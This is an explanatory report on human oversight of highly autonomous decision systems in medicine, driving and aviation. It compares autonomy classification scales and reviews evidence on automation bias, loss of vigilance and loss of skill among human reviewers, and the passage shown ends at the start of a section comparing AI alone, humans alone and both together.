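# Oversight of highly autonomous AI decision systems where safety or health is at risk

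## What is a highly autonomous decision system?

A highly autonomous decision system is a machine or piece of software that decides what to do in a particular case and does it without a person approving the decision first. Some of these systems are old and fairly simple. A fully automatic defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and delivers a shock if one is needed. Others depend on machine learning, such as driverless taxis that choose their own path through traffic and screening software that grades photographs of the retina without a doctor looking at them. Any of these systems can hurt people by taking the wrong action or failing to act when it should.

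Autonomy here means how far a system can decide and act without a person approving or carrying out the decision. It is different from intelligence. The defibrillator's software does one narrow job, but no one has to approve or deliver the shock. A language model that drafts a hospital discharge letter is far more capable but has almost no autonomy, provided a doctor actually reads the letter before signing it.

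### Advising, deciding and acting

When a patient's heart has stopped pumping, a hospital monitor gives advice by sounding an alarm and displaying the rhythm, and a clinician reads the trace and decides whether to shock. Many public places have semi-automated defibrillators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, explains in *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* that a semi-automated model analyses the rhythm and, if it detects one that needs a shock, prompts the user to press a button. The user may be a bystander with minimal training and no basis for disagreeing, so in substance the device makes the decision and the person carries it out. A fully automated model delivers the shock without anyone pressing a button.

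Cars have systems at each of these steps. A collision warning alerts the driver, who decides whether to brake. Some motorway assistants choose when to change lanes but wait for the driver to confirm. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes by itself.

It is usually easy to tell whether a system only decides or also acts, but much harder to tell whether it advises or decides. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy authority, gives an example from policing in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the rating. The risk in such cases is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence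 shows it is wrong. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer (the organisation using the system, such as a hospital or a taxi operator) to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to oversee it accordingly. That seems right for medicine too, because a signature at the end of a process is weak evidence that a person made the decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

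People who write about oversight mostly describe it in terms of a loop. An early statement of the terms appears in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted armed robots into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire while supervised by an operator who can override them, and those that fire without any human input. The civilian definitions are similar. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. When humans are out of the loop, no person watches individual decisions, though people may still check the system as a whole.

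Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on power grids and other critical infrastructure, call the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" the crucial one, because in the first case human approval is part of the decision itself. The two arrangements fail differently when the person does nothing. If a doctor must approve a prescription and is called away, the patient waits, and in an emergency that delay can be deadly. If a safety driver looks at a phone instead of watching a self-driving car, the car keeps going without the safeguard, and nothing visible changes until something goes wrong.

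The terms are handy, and even *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which criticises their use in US defence policy, grants their appeal as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes. But writers disagree about where the boundaries between them are. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts anyone who can intervene in a particular decision as "in" the loop, including people whom others would place "on" it and people who cannot do the job well. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, treated a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was too limited to matter. A weapon's supervisor with half a second to press a stop button would therefore be in the loop under the first definition, while the second would treat the weapon as fully autonomous. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add a further term, human-in-command, which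 Sharma and Pursiainen use for people who set a system's goals, safety limits and thresholds for calling in a human, and then leave it to operate within them.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a lift no longer has a human in the loop if the task is moving the car up and down, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, a passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination but doesn't supervise the driving. For questions of safety, the useful loop is the one around the choice that can injure someone, such as a dose, a shock or a turn across oncoming traffic.

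### Overseeing a decision and overseeing the system

People can keep a great deal of control over a system even when nobody approves its individual decisions. Nobody approves each shock from a fully automatic defibrillator, but manufacturers need the FDA's approval to market the device, which requires valid scientific evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. They need approval again before they change its design, manufacture or labelling. Once the device is on sale, the agency reviews reports on its performance and malfunctions, so people still exercise judgement, but they do so months before a shock or weeks after it.

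Overseeing a decision means being able to change the outcome for an individual patient or journey, whereas overseeing the system means approving it, limiting where and on whom it can be used, monitoring its results and withdrawing it if they are bad.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with software that looks for bleeding in head scans. In real-time oversight, the radiologist reading a scan can overrule the software. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists and safety staff look across many scans for recurring errors or a slow decline in accuracy, and can restrict or suspend the software. In compliance oversight, regulators and compliance officers can order retraining or withdraw certification. One person may hold several of these roles, as when a radiologist corrects a report and then notifies the safety team.

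Neither kind of oversight can replace the other. A radiologist sees one patient at a time and could work for a year without noticing that the software misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. The safety team can see that pattern in its figures, but only after the harm has occurred, and averages can hide the errors that matter most to patients. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because someone can still intervene before an output takes effect. That holds only where there is enough time between the output and its effect for a person to act.

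Some arrangements fall in between. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes monitoring selected samples and having a person examine an output after someone affected contests it. Retrospective review means checking all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. It comes too late to protect the first patient affected by a bad decision, but it may protect later patients.

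Four more terms concern oversight. An operating domain is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather, patients or drugs, within which a system may act by itself. A safe fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue, such as stopping the car or declining the case. Escalation means that the system, or someone affected by it, passes a case to a human decision-maker. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

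Designers have to build in a way for the system to hand control to a person. The EDPS warns that without an explicit mechanism for doing so, software may carry on in an unusual case even when it registers high uncertainty. A handover can also come too late for the person to act. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, gave up control less than one second before impact.

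A highly autonomous decision system includes the people whose choices shape what the machine does, not just the machine and a few inspectors. For an autonomous vehicle, Crootof and colleagues list the engineers who set its confidence thresholds and risk tolerance, insurers, employers who order drivers to use the software, crash inspectors, and city officials who decide on signs and bike lanes. They criticize lawmakers for focusing on the one person visibly involved in an individual decision and leaving the rest unregulated.

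### What already acts without approval

Several kinds of system already operate without anyone approving each decision, even where life or health is at risk. They differ a good deal in who could intervene.

| System | What it does by itself | Who can intervene | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic defibrillator | Detects a rhythm that needs a shock and delivers it | A rescuer beside the patient, by switching it off or disconnecting the pads | Within seconds, before the shock |
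| Automated insulin pump | Adjusts insulin delivery day and night | The patient or a carer, by overriding or suspending it; a clinician, by changing settings | Minutes, if someone notices; about three months at a routine clinic review |
| Retinal screening software | Issues a result: refer to a specialist, or screen again in 12 months | An eye specialist, after a positive result; nobody by default after a negative one | At the follow-up visit, or up to a year later |
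| Driverless taxi | Steers, brakes and chooses manoeuvres | A passenger, by asking it to stop; remote staff, by advising or helping a stuck car | Seconds to minutes, too slow for an imminent crash |
| Emergency landing system in a light aircraft | Picks an airport, flies there and lands | A pilot who is fit to fly, by disengaging it | At once, if there is such a pilot; otherwise nobody can |

The defibrillator leaves the least time for a person to check its decision. Today's Medical Developments (2013) described one fully automatic model that gives a brief spoken countdown and typically delivers the shock within 14 seconds of starting its analysis. A rescuer can use that time to get clear of the patient, but it is too short for a second opinion on the heart rhythm, which most rescuers could not give anyway.

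The patient usually oversees an automated insulin pump, though for a child the overseer may be a parent or a school nurse. Gaube and colleagues describe systems that take readings from a glucose sensor, predict where the level is heading and adjust the background flow of insulin, often while the user sleeps. Too much insulin can cause seizures and loss of consciousness. The user has alarms, trend arrows and the authority to switch the automation off, and may also have symptoms, such as shakiness or sweating, that contradict the display.

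In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* calls it the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. A false alarm is soon discovered because the patient goes on to an eye specialist, but a patient whose damage is missed is told to come back in a year. Retinal screening leaves ample time for a human to check the result, so speed cannot be the only reason for removing human review.

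### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Some of these devices need less and less input from their users. The iLet insulin system, which according to JDRF's *FDA Clears a New Artificial Pancreas System* is meant to "autonomously determine and deliver insulin doses", needs only the user's body weight to start. Instead of counting carbohydrates, users estimate the amount in each meal as small, medium or large, according to the FDA's announcement. PMLive reported in 2026 that Diabeloop's DBLG2 was the first system without obligatory meal announcements to gain both US clearance and the European CE mark. In trials, people who announced no meals during the day spent on average 3 to 6 percentage points less time in their target glucose range than people who announced them all, with no change in overall levels of dangerously low glucose. This is an unusually clear measure of what is lost by removing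 a human input, though the loss varied a lot between individuals. A patient worn out by the routine may well find it acceptable.

Newer, general-purpose AI models are harder to oversee than defibrillators and pumps, which do one job that engineers can test thoroughly. These models now complete long, many-step tasks unaided, and a person who had to approve every step would save little time by using them. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several models interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. General-purpose models are moving towards medical decisions, and Utah is already piloting AI prescribing.

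Staff shortages also encourage greater autonomy. Many health services lack clinicians, and many transport operators lack drivers. If a qualified person must approve each automated decision, the number of qualified people still limits how much the service can do. Part of IDx-DR's appeal, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA approves first AI diagnostic device* noted, was that healthcare providers who do not usually work in eye care could offer the screening.

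One worry is that organisations will remove people too early, before anyone knows which errors those people were catching. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a service for patients of England's National Health Service, which reportedly failed to recognise serious conditions such as heart attacks. It advised patients with no clinician in between.

The other worry is that institutions will keep people in places where they add nothing or make things worse. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions. They take no side on whether to delegate decisions to machines, but they argue that regulators often insert the human carelessly, in ways that make both the person and the machine likely to fail. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that these arrangements often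 fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the human can end up as a legal scapegoat. A useless check also takes up staff time and slows treatment. The button that a bystander presses on a semi-automated defibrillator may be such a check. *Today's Medical Developments* mentions research finding that fully automatic models are no less safe, but the article promotes one such product, and the finding covers a device that does a single, well-understood job.

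## How are levels of autonomy classified?

Engineers, doctors and regulators have drawn up many scales of autonomy, nearly all of which number the steps from full human control to full machine control. On most of them, removing the shock button from a semi-automated defibrillator moves the device up a level, even if its software stays the same. However, the scales rank different things. One may rank how much say a person has over each decision, while another ranks how much of the job the machine does. A system's level on one scale is therefore a poor guide to its level on another.

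### Ten levels of deciding

An early and influential scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer doing part of the work. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, the popular view at the time was that a system was either automated or it wasn't. Sheridan and Verplank replaced that choice with ten levels. In the version that later writers mostly use, they run as follows:

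1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

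Between levels 5 and 6, the human goes from having to approve an action ("in the loop") to being able to veto it ("on the loop"). A fully automatic defibrillator with a spoken countdown is at about level 6, because a rescuer has a few seconds to switch it off. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, which matters for retrospective review because people can't check decisions they don't know about.

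A single autonomy level poorly describes a system that performs some functions alone and others hardly at all. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed grading automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Software that looks for bleeding in head scans would get a high grade for analysis and a low one for action. The resulting profile is more informative than a single level but harder to put into a regulation or an advertisement.

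### Six levels of driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation for road vehicles, the best-known scale today.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
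| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operating domain | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its operating domain and reaches a safe fallback by itself | Nothing; may be a passenger |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing; may be a passenger |

The important division is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, a person drives with the system's help and has to spot whatever it misses, while from level 3 upwards the system drives. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a chart that uses color to separate the levels that need human supervision from those that don't.

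The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. It depends on the role the designers intended for the person, regardless of what the person actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. The driver is neglecting their role but still has it, and the feature is still level 1.

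The levels describe who is driving, so automatic emergency braking doesn't have one, because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't take over any part of the driving on a sustained basis. A regulator who looked only at levels would therefore miss one of the few decisions an ordinary car makes and carries out without approval when someone may be about to die.

### Levels in medicine, aviation and AI agents

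In 2020 Bitterman and colleagues proposed five levels for medical AI, adapted from the driving levels. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists them as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. According to *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short Harvard summary, they wanted a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. A system's level depends on who is responsible for monitoring the patient and responding, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrow the medical setting is. At level 3 a clinician serves as the backup. A level 5 system would work by itself in any medical setting, which Bitterman and colleagues thought was unlikely to be done safely in the near term.

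The top level is easy to misread because "full" automation could mean that a machine does the whole of one job or that it can do every job. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* classes the retinal screening software IDx-DR as full automation. IDx-DR works without a clinician, but it has only one narrow job, so by Bitterman's definition it can't be higher than level 4.

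*Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* credits Yang and colleagues with a 0-to-5 autonomy scale for surgical robots. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a five-level version to the robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots. Forty-two were at level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously. Four were at level 2 and could carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular surgical task. Three were at level 3 and could also generate a plan for the individual patient. None were at level 4 or 5.

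One of the level 3 robots mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at level 4, although they describe much the same procedure. A surgeon approves the plan, and the robot then removes the bone under supervision. Lee and colleagues stress that the surgeon still reviews the plan and decides what the robot should do, while Gumbs and colleagues base their rating on the fact that the machine cuts the tissue instead of the surgeon's hand.

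Gumbs and colleagues also place pacemakers and implanted defibrillators at level 5 "in all but name", because these devices sense, decide and act for years with no clinician in the loop. If that is right, medicine reached the top of the scale decades ago with fairly simple devices. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* states that no surgical robot has reached level 5 yet. Both claims can be true if an implant isn't a surgical robot, but then the highest level medicine has reached depends on which machines we count.

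The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels, each split in two. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and level 3 systems are advanced automation. The sublevels differ in how much authority the system has. At 2A the person directs the system's decisions, and at 2B the system decides and acts under supervision. At 3A the person steps in only after an alert, and at 3B nobody supervises.

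AI agents, which plan and carry out many-step tasks using software tools, are harder to classify because one agent may do several different jobs in an hour. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank them by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer could deliberately give a very capable agent a low level of autonomy. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* is narrower but describes each level in more detail, setting out what the AI can do as an agent, who has authority to decide, the form of oversight, the operating domain and the relative risk.

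### One insulin pump on several scales

Hybrid closed loops are a common kind of automated insulin pump. According to *Fully closed-loop systems*, they automate background doses and occasional corrections but depend on manual input for key events. Before a meal, for example, the user still has to enter the amount of carbohydrate and confirm a dose.

The table applies the definitions above to the two halves of the pump's work. Most of these scales were not designed for insulin delivery, and a careful reader could place several of the entries one level higher or lower.

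| Scale | Background dose, overnight | Dose for a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of deciding (1–10) | 7 or 8: acts, and displays what it did | 5: acts if the user approves |
| Four functions | High on all four | Low on gathering information, high on analysis and action, medium on deciding |
| Driving (0–5) | 3: does the whole task, with the user responding to alarms | 1 or 2: does part of the task |
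| Medical AI (1–5) | 3 or 4, depending on who counts as backup | 2: decision support |
| Surgery (0–5 or 1–5) | 3 if judged like the bone-milling robot, 5 if judged like a pacemaker | 2: carries out a set task |
| Aviation (1A–3B) | 3A: the user steps in after an alert | 2A: the user directs it |
| AI agents (1–5) | 5: the user observes | 3: the user is consulted |

Overnight dosing ranks in the middle of the driving scale but at the top of the scale for agents. Giving the whole pump a single number would also mean choosing between the two columns, and a developer advertising the pump might choose differently from a cautious regulator.

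The medical AI entry depends on who counts as the pump's backup. Bitterman and colleagues had clinicians in mind, but overnight the only backup is a sleeping patient with an alarm, or perhaps a parent in the next room. If that person counts, the pump is at level 3. If only a clinician counts, the pump has no backup and is at level 4, even though its software is the same.

Diabetes researchers have their own levels of automation. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes an early roadmap that started with pumps that stop delivering insulin when glucose is low, followed by pumps that predict highs and lows, and then hybrid systems. The final stages were systems that need very little from the user. *Fully closed-loop systems* notes that specialists still dispute the term "fully closed-loop", which refers to the highest level.

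A level can also be too coarse to show a difference that matters to patients. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports a trial of one hybrid pump, the MiniMed 780G, in adolescents. Those who counted carbohydrates spent an average of 80.3% of the time in their target glucose range, compared with 73.5% for those who announced meals by choosing one of three preset amounts of carbohydrate, a difference of more than an hour and a half a day. Both versions would have the same level on every scale in the table, because in both the user announces the meal and the pump does the rest.

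### What a level leaves out

A level depends on how an organisation uses the software as much as on the software itself. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend that a physician review the findings of AI that screens retinal images. In a clinic that follows this advice, the software is decision support, which is level 2 on the medical scale. If the clinic drops the review, the software moves to level 4 without any change to its code, so a regulator that tracks only new versions would miss the move.

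The official level can also be wrong from the start. When the EDPS presumes that software like the Durham police tool is operating autonomously, it in effect raises the software's level because of what staff do. SAE classifies by expected roles, so its approach would leave the level unchanged.

Levels are also a poor guide to how bad an error would be. The three level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues found were for milling bone, taking prostate biopsies and harvesting hair follicles. A botched hair transplant is distressing but far less serious than a badly cut knee joint. A level 1 robot, with the surgeon controlling every movement, may operate next to a major artery. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure.

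Some researchers therefore grade risk separately. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses four tiers, from R0 for administrative errors with little direct effect on patients to R3 for errors that may cause immediate harm. The insulin pump would be R3 both at night and at meals, although its autonomy differs greatly between them. Risk can also vary between patients. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* gives the example of scheduling a follow-up appointment, which is usually low-risk but becomes riskier if the patient has recently had low blood pressure or worsening kidney function.

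Levels of autonomy don't record how fast a system acts, whether its errors can be reversed, or how many people one fault can affect. Speed is the main difference between retinal screening and a defibrillator's shock. A patient can often treat low glucose with sugar if someone notices in time, but a surgeon can't put milled bone back. A surgeon's slip injures one patient, while a flaw in dosing software could affect everyone who installs the update.

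A middle level of autonomy can be more dangerous than the levels directly above and below it, so risk does not always rise with the level number. At level 2 or 3 of the driving scale, the person has little to do for long periods but must be ready to take over, and people's attention lapses. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested several ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. People did worse when they and the computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone.

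That result comes from one laboratory task, and other researchers doubt that such results carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, in which human factors models were of little use in predicting performance. Their objection applies both to the belief that more automation is better and to the belief that a middle level is always worst. The people who design or approve a middle level should test it with its intended users, because its position on the scale isn't enough to show whether it is safe.

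### The case for keeping levels

Defenders of levels can fairly reply that most of these criticisms are based on expecting too much of them. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the ten levels in the 1978 report were never intended to guide the design of systems. The driving levels serve a more practical purpose by defining who is responsible for what. At level 2 the driver has to watch the road, and that duty doesn't pass to the car when the driver is bored or distracted. Classifying cars by how each driver actually behaves would reward inattentive drivers by treating their cars as more autonomous.

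Ignoring levels also has drawbacks. The FDA puts all 49 of the surgical robots, from remote-controlled arms to the machine that mills bone by itself, in the same moderate-risk class. Lee and colleagues argue that a shared set of levels would give regulators and medical societies a basis for safety standards and rules of surgical practice. They also found that manufacturers had clinical test data for only 19 of the robots, though these included all three at level 3.

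The reply is good, but it depends on the people with the duties understanding the levels. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first level 3 car had reached the European market. Some manufacturers now advertise "L2+" systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. These systems are still level 2 and the driver is still responsible, but the plus sign suggests something close to level 3. The owner's manuals that Kim and colleagues examined for level 2 systems didn't mention levels.

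SAE calls its levels nominal, meaning that they name different arrangements and do not rank them. Hardly anyone treats them that way, and numbering them from 0 to 5 invites comparison. Even specialists can disagree about what belongs on the scale. Kim and colleagues count lane-keeping assistance as level 1, while SAE's own summary excludes it as a momentary intervention. This difference may arise because manufacturers use similar names for systems that nudge the car back into its lane and systems that steer continuously. The joint international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is under review.

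For the public, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers with a few plainly named modes, such as assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. They also want experts to describe the machine's abilities separately from the human's duties. Their evidence is thin, coming mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven European experts. They report from it that policymakers tend to use levels to explain the subject but switch to specific features and requirements when they write rules.

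Using levels to assign duties raises a further difficulty in medicine. On the borrowed scale, responsibility appears to pass from the doctor to the designer as automation increases. *When Doctors and AI Interact* argues that this is too simple, because medical algorithms depend on many people who contributed to them directly or indirectly. A clear duty is also of little use if the person who has it can't carry it out in the time available.

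### What a classification would need to record

An alternative is to choose the form of oversight by risk rather than autonomy level. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a human in the loop when the risk is medium or high, and a human on the loop when it is low. This works for many office decisions. But a defibrillator's shock is about as high-risk as a decision can be, and waiting for a qualified person to approve it could kill the patient. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review causes delay in emergencies, but to deal with that delay, their scheme would at least have to consider time as well as risk.

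*Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes describing a clinical robot along four linked dimensions. They are what the robot can sense, plan or do; what its AI can recommend or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous human input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. This separates the machine's abilities from the human's authority, which a single level runs together. To determine oversight, it would also need the facts about harm and time that levels leave out. For the pump's overnight dosing, a fuller record might look like this:

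| What to record | Entry for overnight background insulin |
|---|---|
| The decision | How much background insulin to give over the next few minutes |
| Who can change it | The patient or a carer, by suspending or overriding the pump, if an alarm wakes them |
| Time to intervene | Minutes |
| Operating domain | A user with type 1 diabetes and a working glucose sensor; meals excluded |
| Safe fallback | Return to a preset dose and sound an alarm |
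| Worst likely harm | Seizure or loss of consciousness; usually reversible if someone treats it quickly |
| Reach of one fault | One patient if a sensor fails; every user if the software is wrong |
| Later review | A clinician, about every three months |

Meal doses would need a separate record because the user plays a different role in them and can make different errors. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal or forget to enter it. The developer and the clinic would have to revise the record whenever they changed who reviews the doses or who may use the pump, even if the software stayed the same.

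## Does a human reviewer make the decisions safer?

A human reviewer makes a system safer if they correct more mistakes than they add. Reviewers do catch errors, sometimes most of them. But they also accept wrong decisions they would not have made alone, and they overturn some correct ones. The balance depends a lot on how often the system is wrong, so human review that protects patients from a mediocre system may harm them once the system is very good.

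### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, makes the classic argument that people are poor reviewers of machines. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

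People are bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator can tell which of its decisions to accept.

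Taking over is hard too, because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may no longer be good at running the system. When they have to step in, something unusual is probably happening, so they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

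Bainbridge was writing about people who watch a continuous process. A doctor who must approve each prescription has to act every time, which should help them stay attentive. But if the system is right 995 times in 1,000, approving its decisions may become almost as monotonous as watching a dial that never moves.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that research on people and machines tends to treat human variability as a liability, although it is also an "indispensable asset" that makes many safety measures work. Both views can be right, because people may be valuable in situations the designers didn't foresee and still be bad at spotting one wrong dose among hundreds of correct ones.

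### Automation bias

Automation bias, loss of vigilance and loss of skill can all lead a person to approve a bad decision, but in different ways. A reviewer with automation bias examines the case but gives the machine's answer too much weight. A reviewer who has lost vigilance barely examines the case at all. A reviewer who has lost skill may examine it carefully and still not recognise the error. More time per case would help a reviewer who is rushed, but not one who can no longer recognise a torn ligament on a scan.

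An experiment with knee scans measured automation bias. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 MRI scans for a ruptured anterior cruciate ligament, once with AI advice and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. AI advice raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. It corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times, but 132 times it led a clinician to misread a scan they had read correctly without it. Those 132 cases made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with AI advice.

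The AI still corrected clinicians about six times for every time it misled them. But in nearly half of the remaining errors, the same clinician had been right without help. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, the clinician switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Low-confidence advice was the most likely to mislead, even though the researchers had told participants not to rely on it and had displayed the confidence next to each diagnosis. All 20 clinicians whom the researchers later interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

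*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice made radiologists much worse at reading mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists received what they believed was advice from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. As Sánchez points out, no system in use is wrong nearly that often. The experiment also put no patients at risk. It is therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in practice.

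The tendency may extend to advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally under both labels.

Language models may be harder to check than software that marks a spot on an image. In one trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases. Half could consult unaltered suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted in three cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those given the faulty suggestions reasoned significantly less accurately.

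In practice, clinicians may have the opposite fault and reject good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which a language model raised a red alert when it classified a clinician's documentation as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these outputs and rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%, and the panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. The model was reviewing people in this trial, but the results show how readily people can dismiss correct advice.

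*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a dangerous mistake.

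### Losing vigilance and losing skill

A familiar worry is that people who supervise self-driving cars will lose vigilance, as in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Radiologists may similarly come to assume that an image is normal if the AI hasn't marked it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but a missing alert may mislead readers as much as a false one.

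Evidence from everyday practice is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists using software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or started checking less carefully. An agreement rate, the share of cases where the reviewer reaches the same decision as the system, can't distinguish these explanations. The agreement rates in Utah's AI prescribing pilot have the same problem.

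Later scans give some indication of whether the overrides were correct. After radiologists overrode the software to diagnose a clot, both the software and the radiologist found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. Many of the overrides may have been mistakes, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots before the follow-up scan.

The best-known evidence of lost skill in medicine comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. They studied how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies done without AI. Sánchez gives the figures for 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

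If AI caused that fall, doctors who had spent years learning to find adenomas lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. But the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the mix of patients or another trend could also explain the fall. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on the question.

While in use, AI also raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial with 685 patients. A hospital where the software is always available could therefore still find more adenomas even if its doctors lost some skill. The loss would matter more in a hospital that relied on its doctors to catch the software's errors or take over when it failed.

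### AI alone, human alone and both together

A hospital deciding whether to remove a human reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Many studies don't measure this, because they compare AI-assisted doctors only with unassisted ones.

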